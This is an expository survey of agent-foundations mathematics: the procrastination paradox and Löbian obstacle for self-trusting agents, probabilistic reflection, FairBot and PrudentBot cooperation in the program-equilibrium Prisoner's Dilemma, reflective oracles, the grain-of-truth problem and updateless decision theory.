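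The same argument works for the infinite sequence. Suppose agent i presses the button unless Tᵢ proves that some later agent will. Tᵢ can prove this by considering two cases for agent i + 1. If Tᵢ₊₁ has no proof that an agent after i + 1 will press the button, agent i + 1 presses it. If Tᵢ₊₁ does have such a proof, then an agent after i + 1 will press it, because Tᵢ proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound. Either way, some agent after i presses the button, so agent i doesn't. This holds for every i, so no agent presses the button, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

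Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, one of the December 2013 reports, gives the general theorem, which Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model obeys the axioms but contains extra "numbers" that nobody could reach by counting up from 0. In such a model somebody does press the button, but at a time that never comes in the real world. Yudkowsky also credits Jacob Hilton and says that most of the work written up in the report took place at earlier workshops.

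This changed what counts as a solution to the Löbian obstacle, because any proposal that lets agents trust one another forever also has to explain why they would ever press the button. An agent limited to ZFC can't prove that its successor will press the button, so it presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. Agents that start from PA+3 are safe for the same reason, since three of them might put off pressing the button but the fourth has no equally strong successor it can trust.

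### Trusting the next theory a little less

At the December 2013 workshop Fallenstein and Christiano found an infinite sequence that avoids the false theorems by proving less. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, builds each Tₙ from Peano arithmetic and a single extra axiom:

If n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

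A computer can check whether any particular n codes such a proof. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, the check always shows that n does not, so each Tₙ proves that the next theory is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no number codes such a proof, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent. This gap prevents the theories from proving too much about the sequence as a whole.

To show that the theories are consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent and lets n be the code number of the first proof of a contradiction. The condition in Tₙ's extra axiom would then be false, so Tₙ would prove no more than PA. Tₙ₋₁ would amount to PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that every theory on this finite list is consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀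 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and from this prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the later theories follows one by one. If T₁ were inconsistent, for example, T₀ could prove both that T₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so T₀ would be inconsistent too.

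For some goals, an agent only needs to know that its successor's theory is consistent, which is weaker than knowing that everything the theory proves is true. Suppose the goal is never to destroy the world, and a computer could check, for each time t, whether the world still exists at t. If Tₙ₊₁ proved that the world would always survive, and this were false, there would be some time at which the world was gone. Tₙ₊₁ could prove that too, so it would be inconsistent. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so an agent that uses Tₙ can rely on Tₙ₊₁'s proof that the world will survive.

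The agents also keep most of their mathematical strength. Each theory proves something the next doesn't, but logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, and a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever. From some point on, all the theories are equally strong by this measure.

The method's weakness is that it only covers goals whose failure would show at some particular moment, such as the world always surviving. It doesn't cover a goal such as someone eventually pressing a button, because no amount of waiting can show that the button will never be pressed. Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that add up rewards over time and give later ones less weight, with a limited total weight. Such an agent can compare two plans using inequalities about finite stretches of time, and a computer can check each inequality if the rewards are computable. This covers many of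 the goals one might want a machine to have, but Fallenstein and Soares still called a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

### Probability in place of truth

Christiano had brought a different idea to the first workshop, in November 2012. Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate True for which True('φ') ↔ φ holds for every sentence φ of the language, because the language would then contain the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Christiano proposed assigning probabilities to sentences and letting sentences in the language refer to those probabilities. Below, P(φ) is the probability the reasoner assigns to φ, and P('φ') is the reasoner's own name for that number, which can appear inside other sentences.

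The reasoner can't know all its own probabilities exactly. Let G be the sentence "P('G') < 1", a version of the liar sentence. If the reasoner gave G a probability below 1 and knew this, it would be certain that G was true, so the probability would have to be 1. If it gave G probability 1 and knew this, it would be certain that G was false, so the probability would have to be 0.

Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a LessWrong post on the result, gives the weaker principle that the workshop settled on. For all rational numbers a and b:

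if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The reasoner can therefore be certain of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not always of their exact values. For the liar, P(G) must be 1. For any number below 1, such as 0.999, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is higher, but it is also certain that P(G) is below 1. These beliefs are odd, but they don't lead to a contradiction.

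Yudkowsky uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If its probability were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain that the sentence was true. If it were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that the sentence was false. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.3. The reasoner will say that the probability is above 0.2999, but it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the claim that it is below 0.3. One commenter pointed out that programmers put up with much the same limitation, since they don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

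### Why such probabilities exist

The principle is only useful if some assignment of probabilities obeys it. An assignment is coherent if it gives probability 1 to the axioms and to logical truths, and follows the ordinary rules of probability. A coherent assignment P may still give wrong probabilities to statements about its own values. F(P) is the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement about P of the form a < P('φ') < b. The assignments in F(P) describe P correctly, though they may not describe themselves correctly. The theorem needs a P that belongs to F(P).

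Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to F(P) if some conditions hold. The space of coherent assignments must be compact and convex. It is compact because all probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and convex because an average of two coherent assignments is coherent. F(P) must also be nonempty and convex for every P. It is nonempty because the symbol P can simply refer to the assignment that the list describes, which makes the whole list true. It is convex because an average of two assignments that are certain of the list is also certain of it.

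The last condition is that F has a closed graph: if P₁, P₂, ... approach P, and Q₁, Q₂, ..., with each Qₖ in F(Pₖ), approach Q, then Q is in F(P). The principle uses "<" to ensure this. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₖ(φ) for every large enough k. Each of those Qₖ assigns probability 1 to the statement a < P('φ') < b, so Q does too. The argument would fail for statements that give P('φ') an exact value, because a sequence can approach a value without ever reaching it.

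Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász nearly missed this result. According to Yudkowsky, the four spent the week proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea could not work or would not help a self-modifying AI. They found something promising a day after the workshop was supposed to end. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. One reader noticed that the main theorem was trivial as stated, because a missing prime mark limited it to sentences that did not mention P. The proof did establish the stronger claim.

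### What the result leaves out

Kakutani's theorem implies that a suitable P exists but gives no method for finding one, and no program can compute such a P. P gives probability 1 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves and 0 to every sentence it refutes. A program that could compute these probabilities even roughly could therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this for all sentences.

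A later forum post, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, reports that Sam Eisenstat and its author found a P that is computable in the limit. This means a program can keep revising its guess at each probability so that the guesses approach the right value, without ever being able to compute how close they are. The post describes the method as "technical and not fundamental".

The result also did not achieve self-trust. Yudkowsky warned at the time that the obstacle would remain until someone had both a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. Fallenstein then found that replacing proofs with these probabilities does not avoid the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox recurs in almost the same form, and they used it as their example of a problem outside proof-based systems.

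A reader of Yudkowsky's post found a further problem. Let G be the sentence "P('G') < 0.1", which must have probability 0.1. An agent can take action A, which yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or action B, which always yields 5. Since G is false with probability 0.9, A yields 9 on average. But some P obeys all the rules and still leads the agent to take B. The agent is certain that it will take B and believes that if it took A, G would probably be true. Because it never takes A, it never tests this belief. The reflection principle barely constrains beliefs about actions the agent is sure it won't take, but the agent needs sensible beliefs about those actions to compare its options.

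MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) reports that Christiano gave a talk on the work at Harvard in October 2013. According to Open Philanthropy's record of a conversation that month, he was writing a version for a journal. Demski and colleagues were still citing the early draft in 2025.

### Soares's missing paper and Demski's theorems

In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares wrote that, while working mainly on something else, he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem". In a footnote he promised a paper soon, "Or, at least, eventually". He also said he was not putting much time into writing papers, and he explained MIRI's decision to stop sharing its research by default. The paper seems never to have appeared. Demski and colleagues do not cite one, and they refer readers to the 2013 draft for details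 of the obstacle. Soares may well have been right, but it is hard to give much weight to a solution that other researchers can't examine.

Demski and colleagues instead replace proofs with expected utility. They start from Armstrong's April 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which comes in two versions.

In UDT 1.1, the agent calculates once, at the start, what it will do after every possible observation. Suppose that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, not on how it is built. Then for any plan that involves rewriting itself, there is another plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the rewrite. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying, and they are right, because an agent that makes every decision at the start has no later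 decision-maker to trust.

In the older UDT 1.0, the agent works out each action separately as it comes up, though it still judges by its original beliefs. It can therefore fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too and gets only $5. This agent would gain by rewriting itself, so a theorem about UDT 1.0 has to assume that no such situations arise.

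The most interesting theorem in *Understanding Trust* is about an agent that knows the rule its later self will use to choose, but not what it will choose. The shop owner is in a similar position with her manager. According to the theorem, the agent will not prefer to rewrite itself if each possible rewrite changes only a single response and the agent values its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They call their results sketches and say that such theorems are still far from practical advice.

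The agents that Demski and colleagues describe also need probabilities about their own probabilities. They suggest the system from the 2012 workshop as a way to make this rigorous, but no computer could run it, so they turn to logical inductors as a more realistic option.

Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni have since joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution, an organisation that focuses on automating alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists a project on trust and legitimacy that continues this work. He doubts that the team's research will be of much use if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally thinks that delaying or stopping the race to build it is more urgent.

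## Agents that reason about one another

Löb's theorem keeps an agent from fully trusting a successor that uses the same proof system, but it can help two programs cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each reads the other's source code before it moves. The payoffs are again 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs play once, so neither can punish the other later.

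Game theorists had studied this game long before MIRI's workshops. In the 1980s Ken Binmore imagined players as computer programs that exchange their code before a game, though he thought it would still be irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, but so do some pairs that cooperate.

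### From CliqueBot to FairBot

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described it in the 1980s, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

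CliqueBot is brittle, however. Adding a comment to one copy, or translating it from Python into C++, produces two programs that defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it. Running the opponent's code to see what it does doesn't work either, because two programs that both try this will simulate each other forever.

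FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

When FairBot plays against another FairBot, both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved this in an unpublished draft, which Barasz and colleagues credit. Each program's search for a proof seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to predict the outcome in a version of this case, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

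The proof also works for two FairBots written by different people. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The symbol ∧ means "and".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, and FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B. PA can establish this by examining the code, so it proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. Putting these together, PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
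3. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Chaining steps 3 and 2 gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

A and B are therefore both provable, so each FairBot finds the proof it searches for and cooperates. Neither player could gain by submitting another program, because no program gets more than 2 against a FairBot.

The result depends on the direction of FairBot's rule. By the same argument, two programs that cooperated unless they could prove that their opponent would defect would prove that both defect, and would therefore defect, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

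FairBots can cooperate without sharing a programming language or even a proof system. They cooperate if some common system can carry out the argument above and each FairBot's own system proves everything the common one does. Barasz and colleagues give the example of two FairBots that cooperate even though one's axioms include the consistency of PA and the other's include its inconsistency.

### PrudentBot and its second check

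FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that this isn't decency, though it may look like it. They give the example of a man with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect his friends. The virus could stay mild, or it could mutate and put him in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The virus is a CooperateBot, because it will almost certainly stay mild whatever he does, but nobody thinks he should spread it in return.

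They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if its opponent passes two checks:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

Here PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It is weaker than the PA+1 that an agent could use to approve successors, whose axioms implied that every theorem of PA is true.

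The check involving DefectBot needs the stronger system because proving that a program such as FairBot defects requires proving that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If PrudentBot made both checks in PA, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies. If it made both in PA+1, it would still defect against its copies, because their defection against DefectBot would then depend on the consistency of PA+1.

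With the checks as they are, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that this proof exists. PA can therefore prove that FairBot passes this check, and hence that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. This condition has the same form as FairBot's rule, so the five-step proof applies again and the two programs cooperate. By the same reasoning, two PrudentBots cooperate with each other.

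Each cell of the table gives the moves of the row program and the column program (C for cooperate, D for defect), followed by their payoffs in the same order.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | CC: 2, 2 | CD: 0, 3 | CD: 0, 3 | CC: 2, 2 | CD: 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | DC: 3, 0 | DD: 1, 1 | DD: 1, 1 | DD: 1, 1 | DD: 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | DC: 3, 0 | DD: 1, 1 | CC: 2, 2 | DD: 1, 1 | DD: 1, 1 |
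| FairBot | CC: 2, 2 | DD: 1, 1 | DD: 1, 1 | CC: 2, 2 | CC: 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | DC: 3, 0 | DD: 1, 1 | DD: 1, 1 | CC: 2, 2 | CC: 2, 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other four against every opponent in the table except CliqueBot, which cooperates only with copies of itself.

### What the April 2013 workshop added

Slepnev's proof came before the workshop. Barasz and colleagues say they developed the rest of the project there, and its main product was a general theory of such programs. They define a modal agent as a program whose move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because a modal agent treats any two provably equivalent opponents alike, even if their source code differs.

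An algorithm based on the provability logic GL can work out how any two modal agents play. It assigns each statement a truth value at each level, numbered from 0. At any level, □φ is true if φ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □φ is true there, even the claim that PA proves a falsehood. The algorithm works out the moves level by level until they stop changing, and the final moves are the ones the agents actually play.

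| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | D | C |
| 2 | C | D | D |
| 3 and above | C | D | D |

PA proves exactly those statements that are true on every level, so it proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. It can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which is false on level 0. PA+1 can prove this because it adds the axiom that PA is consistent, which excludes level 0. Two of the paper's authors wrote a computer program that confirmed their results.

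The theory also explains why PrudentBot has to consider DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent looks only at how its opponent plays against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot will then find that proof and cooperate, and PA can prove this too. The agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since both provably cooperate with it, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot as well. To tell them apart, it has to consider how they play against a third agent, such as DefectBot.

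### Why no program is best

Barasz and colleagues hoped to show that some modal agent was in some sense the best possible, but they ran into several obstacles. Among programs in general, none can do best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Modal agents can't single out a program by its code, but if two of them ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it punishes the behaviour that makes PrudentBot successful.

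Opponents that are slow to cooperate pose another difficulty. WaitFairBot is a variant of FairBot that always defects on the first several levels of the algorithm, with the number set by its author. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with a WaitFairBot that waits long enough. WaitFairBot looks the same as DefectBot on the early levels, so the agent is already committed to defecting by the time WaitFairBot can cooperate.

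JustBot shows that whether an agent can be exploited depends on its opponents. It cooperates with any program that cooperates with FairBot. Modal agents can't tell JustBot from FairBot, so they can't exploit it. But a program that isn't a modal agent can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with the exact FairBot program that JustBot uses as its test.

Barasz and colleagues thought that PrudentBot might be good enough in practice, since they didn't expect TrollBots to arise naturally. This is plausible, but it depends on which opponents are likely, which the theory doesn't cover. They also left open what happens in games with three or more players, and in games with several good outcomes, where two provers can agree to cooperate but still have to settle on how. Some of this work continued on the forum. Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* lists posts on modal agents in other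 games and on cooperation based on prediction.

### Programs with limited time

The original FairBot is not strictly a program, because no computer can always determine whether a statement has a proof. Critch, who was at MIRI, limited each FairBot to searching for proofs of at most k characters. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, so it was unclear whether these limited FairBots would still cooperate with each other.

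Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If a system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. This requires that proofs not grow too much longer when the system encodes them to reason about them. Critch expected the encoded length to be roughly proportional to the original, which easily meets this requirement.

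To apply the theorem, let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. They cooperate if they find a proof of p(k) within the limit, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k. The theorem then implies that they cooperate for large k. The proof fits within the limit because a single argument covers all large k. Adapting it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits, while the limit is k characters.

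Two different programs can also cooperate in this way. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the other will cooperate, and each must set a higher limit for opponents with longer code. Any two programs that meet these conditions cooperate if their limits are above some threshold.

Critch used the result to argue against causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so a causal theorist could say that one of them should print "defect" and collect 3 instead of 2. But no program ever gets 3 against a FairBot. A program that was going to print "defect" would have different code, or would get a different result from the same code, and the FairBot would have found no proof that it cooperates.

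These programs are still impractical, because searching every possible proof of up to k characters takes time that grows exponentially with k. Barasz and colleagues had already called their own setting artificial, with its perfectly reliable exchange of code and intractably long computations, and claimed only that this kind of cooperation was possible.

### Do different cooperators cooperate?

If several designers each solve the problem differently, their programs might still defect against one another, as CliqueBots do. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, checked whether four designs avoid this. They include FairBot, an adjusted PrudentBot, and a program by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's.

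The remaining design, Oesterheld's own, uses no proofs. With a small probability ε it simply cooperates. Otherwise it runs its opponent's code and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other, but at each step there is some chance that the simulation stops with cooperation, so it eventually ends and both cooperate. The small chance of unconditional cooperation must not be too tempting to exploit. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is a best reply as long as ε is at most one half. (Oesterheld's own figure is two thirds, because his payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0.)

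All four designs cooperate with one another. When FairBot plays the copying program, it cooperates if there is a proof that the copier cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the copier, whether or not it copies. So if there is a proof that the copier cooperates, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

PrudentBot needed its adjustment because the copier occasionally cooperates even with DefectBot. The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It can't prove this about the copier, so it defects. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a certain probability. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. The results are encouraging for FairBot's basic idea, but PrudentBot's failure before the adjustment suggests that extra conditions for cooperation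 can easily exclude a harmless partner that the program's designer did not foresee.

### Learned policies

Most agents trained today are neural networks, which are hard for a FairBot to interpret. A network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers or more, and two networks that behave alike may have quite different numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by representing each agent's policy as ordinary source code. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the opponent's code and writes a program in response, then revises it using error messages and scores from test games. The two sides take turns, each improving its program against the other's latest version. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first using language models to read opponents' code in this way.

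In three simple coordination games, the programs reached the best joint outcome almost immediately. They did much worse in a grid world where two agents had to collect food together. Performance there varied widely and fell in the later rounds, so the procedure returned the best pair it had found, which came from step 16. Results from such a small model don't indicate what current models could do.

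The link to FairBot is weak. Both players received the same payoff in the coordination games, so neither had an incentive to defect. The language model also reads the opponent's code beforehand and writes a fixed reply, so the finished program doesn't read code itself. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a program that can't read code is to defect. To cooperate as FairBot does, the programs themselves would have to respond to one another's code.

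### Reflective oracles

FairBot's method needs a definite move to prove something about, which is a problem in the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. If both were deterministic programs that could predict each other, no pair of choices could satisfy both, because player 1 would always pick the same as player 2, and player 2 would always pick the opposite of player 1.

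Game theory's usual answer is to let players randomise. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. But the theory starts from a list of the players and treats them as special, whereas a program in the real world has to recognise other agents as part of its surroundings. *Welcome!*, the forum's opening post, announced a model that gives no agent this special status, and *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) later set it out in terms of programs.

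An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. This one accepts a program M, which may toss coins and may consult the same oracle, and a probability p. Suppose that M always finishes and returns 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
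- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, at random.

The oracle avoids the usual paradox because it can randomise. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, then return the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer 1 and the program would always return 0; if it were below one half, the oracle would answer 0 and the program would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, so the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies the rules for all programs at once, using the same kind of fixed-point theorem as for the probabilistic truth predicate.

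### Matching pennies with an oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose the better of two actions, 1 and 0. Let u(1) and u(0) be their expected payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes down a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

E returns 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half and takes the action the answer indicates. It never has to run E, so two agents can reason about each other without an endless loop.

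In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let winning be worth 1. Let x be the probability that player 1 chooses heads, and y the probability that player 2 does.

1. Player 1 expects y from heads and 1 − y from tails, so its program E returns 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1) / 2, which is y.
2. Player 2 expects 1 − x from heads and x from tails, so its program returns 1 with probability 1 − x.
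3. If y were above one half, the oracle would tell player 1 to choose heads, so x would be 1. Player 2's program would then return 1 with probability 0, the oracle would tell player 2 to choose tails, and y would be 0. This is a contradiction.
4. If y were below one half, player 1 would choose tails and player 2 would choose heads, so y would be 1, another contradiction. So y is exactly one half.
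5. If x were above one half, player 2 would always choose tails, and if x were below one half, player 2 would always choose heads. Neither fits with y being one half, so x is one half as well.

Both players therefore choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, not from a decision by either player to randomise. Each player asks the oracle a question whose answer the rules leave open, and the oracle can only answer consistently by answering at random.

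Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions follow its rules. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game also corresponds to some reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play, and the theory does not explain why they should play that one rather than another.

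These agents follow causal decision theory, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. The oracle lets them predict each other, but this is not enough to make them cooperate as two FairBots do.

### The grain of truth

In matching pennies with an oracle, the players already know how the others behave, but real players have to learn it. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, start with probabilities over the others' possible strategies, update them by Bayes' rule, and always choose the best reply. They proved that such players come arbitrarily close to playing a Nash equilibrium if each gives some positive probability, called the grain of truth, to the strategies the others really follow.

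The condition is hard to meet because the other players are choosing best replies too, so the set of strategies that a player considers possible must include the best replies of players who consider that same set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player thinks that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems about to defect and then defect first, and this strategy is already in the set. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the set. For over twenty years the only known solutions were small examples like this one, and several theorems suggested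 that no large set could meet the condition.

Leike and colleagues used the set of all strategies that a program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy. It also includes the best replies, because the oracle lets a player both compute its predictions and compare its actions. A player's overall prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of all such programs. Some of these programs never finish, but the oracle assigns their missing probability to one outcome or another, so the player can still compute the average. The player then compares actions as in matching pennies, by querying the oracle about which is worth more. Ordinary approximation would not be enough, since no finite number of decimal places can confirm that two actions are worth exactly the same.

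They also proved that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and proposes rough answers to the first few. It runs the programs in those questions for a few steps to see whether any answer breaks the rules, and changes the answers if one does. At each stage it considers more questions, longer runs and more exact answers. Each answer converges, so the players' strategies are computable in the limit too.

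### When the players don't know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules of the game. A player who doesn't know the rules may never learn them, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know what game they are playing. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always chooses heads. Each is convinced that if it departs from its routine, it will never be rewarded again. The player who always chooses heads needs a mismatch to win, so it wins only a third of the time. It could easily do better, but its belief keeps it from experimenting.

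Thompson sampling avoids this problem. From time to time, the player picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, favoring more probable ones, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This makes it explore enough to learn. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing close to a best reply approaches 1. However, this result gives up Kalai and Lehrer's assumption that players choose what they believe to be best at each moment.

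Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, returned to the original problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They acknowledged that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution because it focused on unknown games. They supplied the missing proof for repeated games with known rules. Players who always choose the best reply come close to a Nash equilibrium without needing to know that the others reason in the same way. The strategies are again computable in the limit.

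Wyeth and colleagues also answered an older objection by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, heads and tails will almost never be worth exactly the same. Rational players will then have no reason to randomise, so they must either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value. This is a valid answer to the theorem, but it makes the players' randomness depend on exact ties created by the oracle, so the result is harder to apply to any real machine.

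The oracle is also useful for analyzing Self-AIXI, a 2023 design for an agent that chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones instead of planning them. Its designers assumed that the policies it considers include its own, but gave no example of a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set.

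All these results require every player to consult the same oracle. This is a strong assumption, because the oracle also determines which equilibrium the players reach. Wyeth and colleagues say it is hard to see what could justify the assumption for separate agents. They find it more reasonable for a single agent predicting itself, and suggest more tentatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

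## Choosing by proof, and the problem of counterfactuals

FairBot and PrudentBot follow rules that their designers wrote for the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent with a general decision theory would have to work out for itself what to do in any situation. MIRI's researchers mostly tried to build such an agent on updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy that looks best before it has observed anything. A policy specifies a response to each thing the agent might observe.

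### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard test comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post of March 2009. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. It asks for $100 if the coin lands tails and pays $10,000 if it lands heads, but only to someone it predicts would have handed over the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega, which will never return, explains all this and asks for the money.

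Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying only costs the agent $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential agents both refuse at that point, though both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. An updateless agent pays, because it still judges its policy by the beliefs it had before the toss.

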